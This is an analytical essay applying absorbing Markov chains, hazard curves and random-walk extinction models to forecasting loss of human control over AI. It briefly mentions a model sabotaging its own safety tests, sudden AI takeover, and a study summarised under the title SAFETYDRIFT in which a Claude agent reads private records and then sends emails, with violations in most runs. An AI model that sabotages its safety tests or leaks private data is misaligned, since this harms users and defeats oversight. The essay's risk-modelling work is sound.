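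### Do smooth curves miss absorption?

A smooth trend line cannot represent a catastrophe that happens when something crosses a point of no return. A hazard curve can represent when this happens, because any first-passage time has a hazard curve with exactly the same timing, but it does not represent the crossing itself.

To see this, let f(t) be the probability density of the first-passage time and let S(t) again be the survival probability. Define the hazard rate as:

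λ(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Over a short interval dt, the survival probability then falls by f(t) × dt, as in the threshold model. Adding up these losses again gives S = e^(−H), so the hazard curve gives the same probability of absorption by every date. If the process moves in separate steps, the chance of absorption at each step, given survival until then, determines these probabilities instead. For example, suppose the man who wanders between his home and a bar starts in the middle of the street. After two steps he has either reached one end or returned to the middle, with equal probability. Tossing a coin after every second step and stopping at the first head would give the same distribution of stopping times.

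The equivalence also means that we cannot infer the mechanism from the timing. *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to the inverse boundary crossing problem* (2011) proves that, for a given randomly moving quantity and survival curve, some moving boundary produces that curve. *Higher-Order Regularity of the Free Boundary in the Inverse First-Passage Problem* (2021) traces the problem to a case in which the required curve was exponential, which means a constant hazard. So even a steady risk of 1% a month, which looks like pure chance, could come from a randomly moving quantity reaching a boundary.

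The shape of the curve can be ambiguous too. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) discusses heart attack patients, whose death rate is very high at first and then falls sharply. The survivors may be recovering, or the frailest patients may have died first without anyone's own risk falling. Likewise, a forecaster whose estimated AI hazard falls after 2040 may expect the world to become safer, or may think that catastrophe will already have happened by then in the most dangerous possible worlds.

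### What the curve leaves out

Aalen and Gjessing also give an example with five transient levels above an absorbing state. The process moves up at a rate of 1.5 and down at a rate of 1 per unit of time, which we can call a year. The hazard settles at 3.7% a year among processes that have survived a long time. Only processes on the lowest level can be absorbed by their next move. About 3.7% of the survivors are there, each with a hazard rate of 1 a year, and the rest have a hazard of zero until they reach that level. *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* gives the general rule that the overall hazard is the average of the absorption rates from each state, weighted by the share of survivors in it.

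A forecaster who knows the current level can predict much more than one who has only the overall curve. A fall to the lowest level is a warning, because the hazard jumps from zero to 1 a year while the curve stays at 3.7%. Recovery is still possible, since the next move from the lowest level is upwards 60% of the time. The levels also make it possible to calculate the effect of an intervention, which can't be done from the curve alone. For example, doubling the rate of upward moves cuts the long-run hazard from 3.7% to about 0.6%.

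Interventions can also take time to work. As Aalen and Gjessing point out, a driver who falls asleep is in danger immediately, whereas high blood pressure leads to a heart attack through a disease that develops over years. Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe resembles the blood pressure case, because the danger from the next shock depends on how far society has already weakened. A programme to rebuild resilience might not lower this year's hazard but could still prevent a collapse a decade later.

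The extra detail is useful only if someone can observe the state, at least roughly. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review threshold models of events ranging from deaths to the end of industrial strikes, and note that the underlying process is usually hidden. Lenders face the same problem. *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* describes a firm whose managers can see a default coming while the market, which has less information, is taken by surprise. A threshold model suits the managers, while a hazard model of the same default suits the market. According to *Credit risk with asymmetric information and a switching default threshold* (2019), the drawback of the hazard model is that it does not connect the risk to its underlying causes.

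AI companies and the public may be in a similar position, although neither credit paper makes this comparison. A member of the public might reasonably assume a hazard of 1% a month, but an engineer who has just caught a model sabotaging its own safety tests should probably assume a higher one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* falls between the two kinds of model. Its hazard depends on capability and safety knowledge, so a policymaker can simulate a pause or a larger safety budget and get a new curve. But once the policymaker has chosen a plan, both quantities follow a fixed schedule, so every simulated world that reaches month 12 under that plan has the same hazard. That is enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe by a given date, but deciding what to do after a near-disaster requires a model in which near-disasters can happen and change the hazard.

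## Build a model with a few states and an absorbing one

A model needs at least three states to include a near-disaster. In this invented example, the world is "normal" while people can overrule the AI systems they depend on, "strained" when they have lost some of that control but could still regain it, and "lost" after an unrecoverable outcome. The table gives the yearly probability of each move.

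| This year | Normal next year | Strained next year | Lost next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in the bottom row makes "lost" an absorbing state.

### From yearly moves to expected times

The calculations use only two blocks of the table. Q is the two-by-two block of transition probabilities among the transient states, normal and strained. R contains the probabilities of moving from those states to the absorbing one, which are 0 from normal and 0.10 from strained.

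Q gives the chance of being in each transient state after one year, Q² (Q multiplied by itself) gives it after two years, and so on. Adding up these chances over all years gives the expected number of years that the world spends in each state before it is lost. The sum has a short form, just as 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) for a number x between 0 and 1:

N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)^(−1)

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries in each row of N add up to the expected time to loss from that row's starting state.

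| Starting state | Expected years normal | Expected years strained | Expected years to loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Strained | 60 | 10 | 70 |

You can check the 90 years without matrices. A strained world either recovers or is lost, and recovery is three times as likely, so one spell of strain in four ends in loss. The world therefore goes through four spells on average. Each spell lasts 2.5 years and follows 20 normal years, so the total is 4 × 22.5 = 90 years.

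If better emergency planning doubles the chance of returning to normal, from 0.30 to 0.60, and the chance of staying strained falls to 0.30, the expected time to loss from normal rises to 150 years. If safeguards instead halve the chance of loss to 0.05, and the chance of staying strained rises to 0.65, the expected time rises to 160 years. Under either policy, only one strained spell in seven ends in loss, and the expected number of normal years is 140. The extra ten years under the second policy are all strained, so they may not be worth much.

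The model also has no direct route from normal to lost, so a normal world cannot be lost within a single year. A forecaster worried about a sudden AI takeover would need to add one. Even a 0.5% yearly chance of that move cuts the expected time to loss from 90 years to 64, because the world spends most of its time in the normal state.

### Adding a safe ending

Multiplying N by R gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state. With only one such state, that probability is 1 from every starting point, so it cannot help in choosing a policy. The calculation becomes more useful if the model also includes lasting safety as an absorbing state.

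Suppose a normal world has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanently secure, which reduces its annual chance of staying normal to 94%. A world that starts normal then has a 56% chance of being lost and a 44% chance of becoming secure. The chance of loss is 67% for a world that starts strained. Either doubling the return rate or halving the loss rate lowers the 56% to 42%. Halving the loss rate no longer has any advantage over doubling the return rate, because the extra years the world spends strained bring it no closer to becoming secure.

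*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, as chains with two endings, success and failure. It first tests whether a chain suits the data. One test checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Another compares predicted and observed finishing times. In simulated runs from seven agent frameworks, the predicted share of runs that succeeded by each step was within about five percentage points of the share in data kept back for testing.

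### Why the yearly hazard settles

In the three-state example, the hazard in the first few years depends heavily on where the world starts.

| Year | Hazard if the world starts normal | Hazard if it starts strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Both columns approach 1.1% because the mix of surviving worlds stabilizes, as in Aalen and Gjessing's five-level example. In the long run, about 11.4% of the survivors are strained, and a tenth of those are lost each year. This stable mix is called a quasi-stationary distribution. Once the survivors reach it, their number is multiplied each year by about 0.989, the leading eigenvalue of Q.

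*Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) proves that a process starting from such a mix has a constant hazard. It connects the result to human mortality, which rises with age but more slowly, or not at all, among the very old. *Quasi-stationary distributions and sharp metastable asymptotics for birth--death processes* (2026) applies the same principle to animal populations with a strong Allee effect.

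A constant rate is a fair approximation if the mix settles long before most worlds are lost. Barbillon, Goldringer and colleagues (2014) give a test for this in *Network impact on persistence in a finite population dynamic diffusion model*, a study of how crop varieties survive among French farmers who exchange seeds. The second eigenvalue of Q divided by the first should be far below the first. In the three-state example, the second eigenvalue is about 0.561, so the ratio is 0.57. The influence of the starting state therefore shrinks to 57% of its previous size each year and to about 6% after five years, while the average world lasts for decades. Hening, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Population Dynamics Under Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity*, find that large animal populations that tend to grow when rare also settle quickly and go extinct only after a long time.

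During that wait, a system can look stable even though it will eventually reach the absorbing state. Barbillon and colleagues show that a common approximation, which treats the farms as independent, can predict that a variety will persist forever at a steady level. In the full model, the variety stays at that level only during the quasi-stationary phase and eventually disappears.

Expected times alone don't show whether a constant rate is a fair approximation. Suppose a strained world has only a 2% chance of recovering and a 2% chance of being lost each year, with everything else as in the original example. The expected times are still 90 years from normal and 70 from strained, but the influence of the starting state now takes about ten years to halve. The hazard eventually settles at 1.3% a year. Applying that rate from the start would give a normal world a 12% chance of being lost in its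 first decade, when the correct figure is 3.6%.

Even in the original example, the settled rate understates the near-term risk just after a shock. It implies a 5.6% chance of loss within five years, but the chance is 24% for a newly strained world and 3.2% for a normal one. The starting state matters less over a century, when the chance of loss is 75% for a world that starts strained and 67% for one that starts normal.

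Ecologists have a formula for this. *Establishment probability in newly founded populations* writes the probability of extinction by time t as:

P = 1 − c × e^(−ωt)

Here ω is the settled hazard rate and c depends on the starting state. For an established population c is 1, but it is lower for a newly founded one, which may die out before it gets established. In the three-state example, c is about 0.79 for a strained start and 1.03 for a normal one. So at any date after the hazard has settled, a world that began strained is 23% less likely to have survived than one that began normal.

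### A chain fitted to AI agents

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fits an absorbing chain to the behaviour of AI agents. In a simulated environment, the researchers gave 40 tasks, such as writing to clients, exporting databases and fixing code, to a version of Anthropic's Claude and recorded 357 runs. After each step, they classified the run's risk by the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. A run counted as a violation if, for example, the agent had read private customer records and then sent an email. From 285 of the runs, they estimated the chance of each move between states in a single step.

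| Current state | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

The probability of eventual violation is 1 from every transient state, largely because of how Dhodapkar and Pishori defined the states. An agent cannot become less exposed to data it has already read, so the chain never moves back to a safer level, and it has no state for finishing a task safely. But only 186 of the 357 runs, or 52%, included a violation. The table implies an average of about 14 steps from safe to violated, while the average run lasted 8.3 steps.

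Agents normally finish their tasks and stop, so Dhodapkar and Pishori focus on the risk over the next few steps. The chance of a violation within five steps is 46.3% from the mild state and 29.5% from the critical state. The chain pools very different tasks, which helps explain why the mild state is more dangerous. Mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, and every run of those tasks ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to those tasks, the five-step risk from the mild state was 85%. In system administration and code debugging, the risk was below 5% from every state.

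Even the violation rates are uncertain, because the classification could not detect whether an agent had removed the private details before sending an email. More importantly, the rates measure violations in individual tasks. Sending an email is irreversible, but the company that sent it continues to operate. The five-step risks therefore don't provide a hazard rate for human extinction or disempowerment.

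### Competing risks over a century

A world can be lost only once, so each danger it faces lowers the chance that another causes the loss. Insurers call these "competing risks". *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a 2023 post by Mohammad Ismam Huda, who has an actuarial background, gives each existential risk its own absorbing state. In a continuous-time chain, the world can change state at any moment, so hazard rates replace the yearly probabilities.

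The estimates come from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next 100 years, Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, about 3.3% each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, 2% from other human-made risks, and 0.1% or less from each remaining danger. If the risks are independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives a total risk of:

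1 − 0.90 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × … = 17.8%

Considered alone, nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the century. In the chain, that probability falls to 0.095%, because another catastrophe may happen first. Eliminating nuclear war lowers the total risk by only 0.082 percentage points, because in some of the cases where it would have caused a catastrophe, another danger causes one instead.

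The chain also needs assumptions about how each hazard changes over time. Ismam chose these for demonstration. They affect when catastrophe happens but not the 17.8%, because each hazard has to add up to Ord's estimate for the century. The next table varies only the path of the AI hazard and, like Ismam, holds it constant after the first century.

| AI hazard during the century | AI catastrophe within 50 years, in isolation | Any catastrophe within 100 years | Expected time to catastrophe |
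|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 17.8% | about 510 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 0.3% | 17.8% | 194 years |
| Doubles every 5 years | 0.01% | 17.8% | about 150 years |

The figure of 194 years comes from Ismam, whose post describes the AI hazard as doubling every five years. But that figure and the post's starting rate both match a doubling time of ten years. The difference has little effect on the century's total but a large effect on the expected time, which depends mostly on the hazard after the century ends. Ord's estimates don't cover that period.

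According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord also warned readers not to treat the estimates as precise and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. A commenter on Ismam's post adds that the estimates include uncertainty about the hazard rates themselves, so treating the rates as known makes the risk accumulate too fast.

### Giving the chain a memory

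All these chains are memoryless, meaning that the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Ismam points out that this can fail in a standard medical model with states for health, sickness and death, because patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die. Ismam thinks any such effect is minor for existential risks, but that seems doubtful for a gradual loss of human control. In the model by Park and colleagues, people's skills fade the longer they leave most of their work to AI, so ten years of strain would leave society less able to recover than one year would.

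The usual solution is to add states. We can split "strained" into a first year and later years, using these invented probabilities:

| This year | Normal next year | Still strained next year | Lost next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of strain | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Later years of strain | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

Spells of strain last as long as before, one in four still ends in loss, and the expected time from normal to loss is still 90 years. But the simpler chain gives every strained world a 10% chance of loss in the next year, while this one gives 4% in the first year of strain and 14% each year after that. The difference matters for deciding how urgently to respond to a crisis.

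A process can also appear to have memory because the model leaves out a variable. In the agent data, Dhodapkar and Pishori found that the current state predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, and adding the previous state raised this to 81.6%. A statistical test rejected the memoryless assumption. This may be partly because the five states don't record the type of task, which an agent's earlier moves hint at. Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor from a 25-state chain, with one state for each pair of current and previous risk levels. It caught 94.7% of violations, the same as the simpler version, with the same rate of false alarms. A chain can therefore fail a test of the memoryless assumption and still be good enough for a particular use.

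Extra states make a model harder to build, because each needs its own probabilities and the number of states can grow quickly. In the seed-exchange model, every farm either has the crop variety or doesn't, so ten farms give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Barbillon and colleagues could not calculate exact results for more than ten farms, so they ran simulations instead.

When loss is rare, even a thousand simulation runs may not include a single case, and the estimated risk would then be zero. One solution, used by Barbillon and colleagues, is to simulate a higher rate of loss on each farm, so that more runs end in extinction, and then weight each run to correct for the change. This makes a small probability easier to estimate, but it cannot correct wrong probabilities in the model.

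### When eventual loss is certain

With fixed probabilities and no safe ending, the three-state chain is certain to end in loss. If the hazard can change over time, the probability of surviving n years is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ is the hazard in the second year given survival through the first, and so on. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) uses this formula for robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings after a mistake. If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, the product shrinks towards zero and eventual failure is certain.

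In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's simulations, a robot arm moved objects around a table and could not retrieve any that fell off. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended in permanent failure rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but being off the table was now a transient state instead of an absorbing one, and none of the runs ended in permanent failure.

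Loss can be certain in the long run even if the hazard falls towards zero. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these hazards grows without limit, so loss is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the probability of loss is only about 13% after a million years and takes around 10^30 years to reach 50%.

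A hazard that halves at regular intervals falls fast enough to keep the eventual probability of loss below 100%. If it starts at 1% a year and halves smoothly every decade, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144. The probability that loss ever happens is then about 13%, and just over half of that risk falls in the first decade. If the hazard takes 50 years to halve instead of ten, the eventual probability of loss rises to 51%.

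Even a tiny hazard would make eventual loss certain again if it stopped falling. Suppose the hazard halves every decade until it reaches 0.01% a year and then stays there. Compared with a hazard that keeps halving, this raises the probability of loss within a century only from 13.4% to 13.6%, but raises the probability within 10,000 years from 13% to 68%.

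## Model a safety margin that drifts and fluctuates

A chain with a few states treats every strained world alike, whether it has almost recovered or is about to be lost. If forecasters can measure the remaining safety margin, they can model it and estimate when it will run out. Ecologists do this with population size. In their standard model, the logarithm of the population follows a steady trend with random fluctuations, and the process stops if the population falls to a threshold.

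Elderd, Shahani and Doak (2003), in *The Problems and Potential of Count-Based Population Viability Analyses*, describe two advances that made the model practical. Lande and Orzack (1988) showed that the model approximates the growth and extinction risk of populations with complicated age structures, so biologists can work from simple counts. Dennis, Munholland and Scott (1991), in *Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species*, then showed how to estimate the trend and the noise from those counts, and applied the method to seven animals, including the whooping crane, the California condor and the Yellowstone grizzly.

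A population's growth over many years is the product of many yearly growth factors, so its logarithm is a sum of many random terms. Such sums tend towards a bell curve whatever the details of each term, which is why the same simple model works for both salmon and bears. Holmes, Sabo and colleagues, in *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting*, tested the model on simulated populations, including salmon with five life stages and a network of 49 connected local populations. It closely matched the risk of steep declines in both.

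### Why fluctuations lower the trend

Suppose a population grows by 32% in good years and shrinks by 28% in bad years, which are equally common. Its average growth is 2% a year. But a good year and a bad year multiply the population by 1.32 × 0.72, or about 0.95, so it typically shrinks by about 2.5% a year. After a fall of 28%, it needs to grow by 39% to recover.

To write this in symbols, let r be the average growth rate and σ² the variance of growth per year. Over a short interval dt, the population is multiplied by 1 + u, where u has an average of r × dt and a variance of σ² × dt. For small u, ln(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2. The average of u² is close to σ² × dt, so the logarithm changes on average by (r − σ²/2) × dt. The drift, which is the average rate of change on the logarithmic scale, is therefore:

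μ = r − σ²/2

In the example, r is 0.02 and σ is 0.3, so μ is 0.02 − 0.045, or −0.025. Lande explains the difference between r and μ using two averages of the yearly growth factors. The arithmetic mean determines the expected population size, while the smaller geometric mean determines how the population approaches extinction.

If nothing stops the process, the average population after 100 years is e^(0.02 × 100), or about seven times its starting size, while the median is e^(−0.025 × 100), or about 8% of the starting size. Only about 7% of runs end above the average, but some of those grow so large that they pull the average far above the median.

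### The probability of crossing by a given date

Now add a threshold. Let x be the natural logarithm of the starting size divided by the threshold, and let T be the first-passage time. Hakoyama (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, gives the standard formula for the probability that the population reaches the threshold by time t:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((−x − μt) / (σ√t)) + e^(−2μx/σ²) × Φ((−x + μt) / (σ√t))

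Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By time t, drift has moved the typical run by μt, and random fluctuations have spread the runs out with a standard deviation of σ√t. The spread grows with the square root of time because good and bad years partly cancel.

The first term is the probability that a run would be below the threshold at time t if runs continued after reaching it. The second is the probability that a run would have crossed the threshold earlier but climbed back above it by time t. With no drift, the two terms are equal, because a run that reaches the threshold is as likely to end up above it as below. The exponential factor corrects for drift, which makes one direction more likely.

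Suppose the threshold is one hundredth of the starting size, so x is ln 100, or about 4.6. After 100 years, the first term is 24% and the second is 12%, so about 36% of runs have crossed the threshold. A modeller who let every run continue and checked only where it stood in year 100 would miss about a third of the crossings, because those runs would have risen back above the threshold, which an extinct population cannot do.

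The average barely reflects these losses. More than a third of the populations disappear, but even if we count each one as zero from the time it crosses the threshold, the average in year 100 is still about seven times the starting size, because the lost populations would have added very little to it.

Over a long enough period, the outcome depends on the sign of the drift. If μ is zero or negative, the population is certain to reach the threshold. If μ is positive, the probability that it ever does so is:

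P(T < ∞) = e^(−2μx/σ²)

Hakoyama gives an example with a drift of 0.1, a variance of 0.1, a starting population of 100 and a threshold of 1. The distance to the threshold is the same as before and the noise is slightly greater, but the drift is upwards.

| Time | Crossed, with drift −0.025 and variance 0.09 | Crossed, with drift 0.1 and variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.2% | 0.5 in 100,000 |
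| 50 years | 9% | 6.6 in 100,000 |
| 100 years | 36% | 9.8 in 100,000 |
| 200 years | 69% | 10 in 100,000 |
| Ever | 100% | 10 in 100,000 |

In Hakoyama's example, most populations soon grow too large to be in much danger, and about two thirds of all extinctions happen in the first 50 years. Hakoyama warns against treating that two thirds as the 50-year risk. It is a share of only the populations that eventually die out, which are one in 10,000.

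When the drift is negative, the waiting times follow an inverse Gaussian distribution, which has a long tail of late extinctions, as Kessler and Shnerb (2023) show in *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes*. The mean waiting time is the distance to the threshold divided by the rate of decline. In the central example, the mean is 184 years, the standard deviation is 163 years, and half the runs cross the threshold by year 134.

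Reducing the noise can help as much as raising the average growth rate. If σ fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the central example and r stayed at 2%, the drift would rise from −0.025 to 0.015. The probability of ever reaching the threshold would fall from 100% to one in a million.

### Estimating the drift and the noise from counts

The drift is simple to estimate from a series of counts:

Estimated μ = ln(last count / first count) / length of the record in years

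To estimate the variance, biologists take the change in the logarithm between each count and the next, and subtract the change that the drift alone would produce. They square the result, divide it by the number of years between the two counts, and average over all the intervals. Dividing by the number of years lets them use records with missing years.

Elderd and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical population of Hooker's fairybell, a lily. Its 12 counts rise from 129 plants in 1982 to 465 in 1997, so the estimated drift is ln(465/129) / 15, or 0.085 a year. The ten counts in between affect the variance but not the drift. The variance is about 2.9 a year (the chapter gives 3.2, because its regression divides by 10 instead of by 11, the number of intervals). If four plants count as effective extinction, the population has a 76% chance of ever falling that low, even though it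 more than tripled during the record.

A single count, 9 plants in 1992, accounts for nearly three quarters of that variance. The previous count was 476, in 1991, and the next was 477, in 1994. Without the 1992 count, the estimated variance falls to about 0.86 and the probability of extinction to 39%. The count should stay in the record if the population really crashed but not if the surveyors missed most of the plants, and someone would have to find out which happened.

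Holmes and colleagues describe how such errors can be detected by comparing variance over different periods. In a true random walk, the variance of the change in the logarithm is ten times as great over ten years as over one. Counting errors don't accumulate, so they add the same amount of variance over either period. In an invented example, the variance is 0.09 over one year and 0.30 over ten. The extra nine years add 0.21, so true fluctuations contribute about 0.023 a year, and the other 0.067 of the one-year variance comes from errors. If the central example's variance of 0.09 included errors of this size, removing them would lower its 100-year risk from 36% to about 12%.

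The same pattern can also appear when a population tends to return to a normal level. Holmes and colleagues fit both cases with a random walk plus independent errors, which is often accurate enough for forecasting declines. But this model does not identify the cause of the pattern, which someone deciding whether to improve the counts or the habitat would still need to know.

### What could play the part of population size?

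One possible safety margin for AI is the capacity of people and institutions to oversee AI systems, relative to what those systems can do. The following example uses invented numbers for illustration.

An AI company's safety rules require people or trusted monitoring tools to review every high-stakes action before its systems take it. The reviewers can now handle ten times as many actions as they receive, so the ratio of capacity to demand is 10. The threshold is 1, where reviewers can only just keep up. The ratio's logarithm fluctuates with a σ of 0.5 a year.

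| Trend in the ratio | Drift | Chance of reaching the threshold within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity outpaces demand | 0.1 | 5% |
| Capacity and demand keep pace | 0 | 15% |
| Demand outpaces capacity | −0.1 | 32% |

Even a company with ten times the review capacity it needs, and no downward trend, has about a one in seven chance of running short within a decade. But it could recover from a shortage of reviewers by hiring more or reducing its use of AI. An index of routine reviews may not show where people would permanently lose control.

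A usable index would need a meaningful scale, a threshold and repeated measurements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a "capability–control gap" as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. It treats the gap as a concept rather than a number because there is no agreed measure of either quantity. Putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable.

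For example, suppose an index of control rises from 0.50 to 0.65 while an index of capability rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The margin between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. If another analyst sets the top of the capability scale twice as high, both capability scores halve, and the margin grows from 0.30 to 0.35. The two analysts are scoring the same AI systems and safeguards, but they disagree about whether the world is becoming safer.

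Dividing control by capability avoids this problem. The ratio falls by 13% on either scale, so its drift doesn't depend on where the analyst puts the top of the scale. But a ratio makes sense only if zero means none of the thing being measured. That is true of animal populations, but an AI system that scores zero on a difficult test may still be able to do a great deal.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests the more promising approach of measuring capability by the demands it places on particular safeguards. The reviewing example does this by counting capacity and demand in the same units. The drawback is that a modeller may need several indices, because spare reviewing capacity doesn't help if an AI system can bypass review altogether, and an overall score could rise while the one safeguard that mattered was failing.

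The paper also gives no numerical threshold for the gap, which may leave enough protection even as it widens or may already be dangerous while constant. Even with better measurements of the gap, finding x, the distance that the formula needs, would therefore require other evidence of the level at which control fails permanently.

Repeated measurements must also be consistent in how much they cover. According to Elderd and colleagues, biologists can count part of a population as long as it is a constant fraction of the whole. Counts of plants with seeds buried in the soil can fail this requirement, because a year with few visible plants may still have plenty of living seeds. Tests of AI systems have a similar weakness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that they sample particular tasks and may leave out the tools and permissions a system has in actual use. If companies give their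 systems new tools faster than evaluators can test them, the tests will measure a shrinking fraction of total capability, and the safety margin will look larger than it is.

Some measures already have long records, such as labour's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking. But its tipping point is unknown, and the model assumes a margin that can grow without limit, which a share of income cannot do. For now, forecasters can use the random walk to explore how a margin might behave, but they have no agreed AI index from which to estimate a probability of unrecoverable outcomes.

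### Where the random walk breaks down

The formula assumes that the drift stays constant. In Hakoyama's example, the risk of one in 10,000 holds only if the population keeps its upward trend forever. If the drift later became negative and stayed negative, extinction would be certain. AI oversight depends on budgets, laws and company policy, and a change in any of these could alter its trend within a year. Hakoyama notes that modellers can let the growth rate depend on outside factors if they have data on them, so an AI model could link the drift to spending on oversight, though the forecaster would then have to predict that spending too.

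The basic model also treats each year's luck as independent, although droughts often last several years. A run of bad years can be especially dangerous. But Ovaskainen and Meerson report that theoretical studies disagree about whether slower environmental changes raise or lower extinction risk, partly because the answer depends on the time frame.

A sudden collapse is a more serious problem. Lande models catastrophes separately, with a population that grows steadily but loses a fixed proportion of its members at random times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety margin starts at 100 times the threshold and grows by 2% a year, but loses 90% of its value once every 50 years on average. A third collapse within a century would take it below the threshold. The probability of at least three collapses in that time is 32%, close to the central example's 36%.

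The two cases would look very different in the data. A 30-year record of the second margin has a 55% chance of including no collapse. An analyst with such a record would see perfectly steady growth, estimate the variance as zero and conclude that there was no risk. Ovaskainen and Meerson describe a related error in models that treat a population's changes as many small steps. These models describe ordinary fluctuations well, but they are generally wrong about the large ones that cause extinction, except when the population's growth rate is low.

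The basic walk also has no density dependence, meaning that its growth rate doesn't change with population size. Ginzburg, Ferson and Akcakaya, in *Reconstructibility of Density Dependence and the Conservative Assessment of Extinction Risks*, warn that extinction probabilities are sensitive to whether density dependence is present and what form it takes. Suppose the habitat in Hakoyama's example can support only the 100 animals that live there at the start. Extinction is then certain, as it is for any bounded population, but Lande's formula gives an average time to extinction of about 50,000 years.

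The noise can also depend on population size. Drake (2005), in *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations*, fitted models to half of 281 laboratory populations of water fleas and used them to predict extinctions in the other half. Models that let the random variation in births and deaths change with crowding predicted extinction rates accurately or with only slight bias. Models that ignored this effect, as forecasts for endangered species usually do, were badly wrong.

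The random walk will overstate the danger if a shrinking AI safety margin alarms governments and companies into slowing deployment or hiring more overseers, and understate it if fading human skills create an Allee effect. Both could happen, with alarm helping at first and lost skills taking over as the margin shrinks further. Data from when the margin was comfortable would be little help in judging which effect would be stronger near the threshold.

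## Decide whether failures are independent or shared

The random walk's single noise parameter, σ, doesn't show whether fluctuations come from many separate accidents or from one cause that affects everything at once. The difference affects whether a bigger safety margin or an extra safeguard would help. Ecologists have worked out how much size protects an animal population from separate accidents (demographic noise) and shared ones (environmental noise).

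### What doubling a population achieves

Melbourne's *Demographic stochasticity* explains why demographic noise fades as a population grows. If each animal's luck contributes a variance of V, the growth rate per head in a population of N animals has a variance of V/N. If V is 1 (an invented value), random births and deaths typically move the growth rate by about 10 percentage points among 100 animals but only 1 point among 10,000. A drought, by contrast, could cut growth by 10 points in both populations.

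The effect on survival is much larger than these figures suggest. Let K be the carrying capacity, and suppose the population tends to grow whenever it is below K. Ovaskainen and Meerson review the main results, which the ecologists Leigh, Lande and Foley derived:

Demographic noise: mean time to extinction ≈ C₁ × e^(bK)

Strong environmental noise: mean time to extinction ≈ C₂ × K^c, where c = 2r/v

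Here r is the long-run growth rate below K, v is the variance that the environment adds to it, and b is a positive number that depends on the growth rate and on how much individuals' outcomes vary by chance. C₁ and C₂ matter little when K is large. In the notation of the random walk, c is 2μ/σ². Lande writes it as 2r/v − 1 because Lande's r is the average growth rate before subtracting the effect of fluctuations.

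Kessler and Shnerb give the intuition. Under demographic noise alone, a population at K dies out through roughly K deaths without a birth, and each further death makes the sequence less likely by some factor. A bad environment shrinks the whole population by a percentage each year, so the number of bad years needed for extinction grows only with the logarithm of K. Suppose, to simplify, that half of all years are bad and a bad year halves the population. A population twice as large then needs one more bad year in a row to die out. The longer run is half as likely, so the average time to extinction roughly doubles when K doubles, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

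| Cause of extinction | Effect on the mean time of doubling K from 500 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Demographic noise, b = 0.02 | about 22,000 times as long |
| Environmental noise, c = 2 | 4 times as long |
| Environmental noise, c = 1 | twice as long |
| Environmental noise, c = 0.5 | 1.4 times as long |
| Long-run decline, with either kind of noise | 11% longer |

The top figure is e^(0.02 × 500). Lande's fuller formula also divides by K, which halves the figure to about 11,000 but hardly affects the contrast. The bottom row follows from Lande's finding that, when long-run growth is negative, the mean time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of K, so a large starting population adds little time.

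Even a modest population can last a very long time under environmental noise if its average growth rate is greater than the variance of that rate, because c then exceeds 1. Lande argued on this basis that earlier authors had been too pessimistic.

### Bad runs, catastrophes and tipping points

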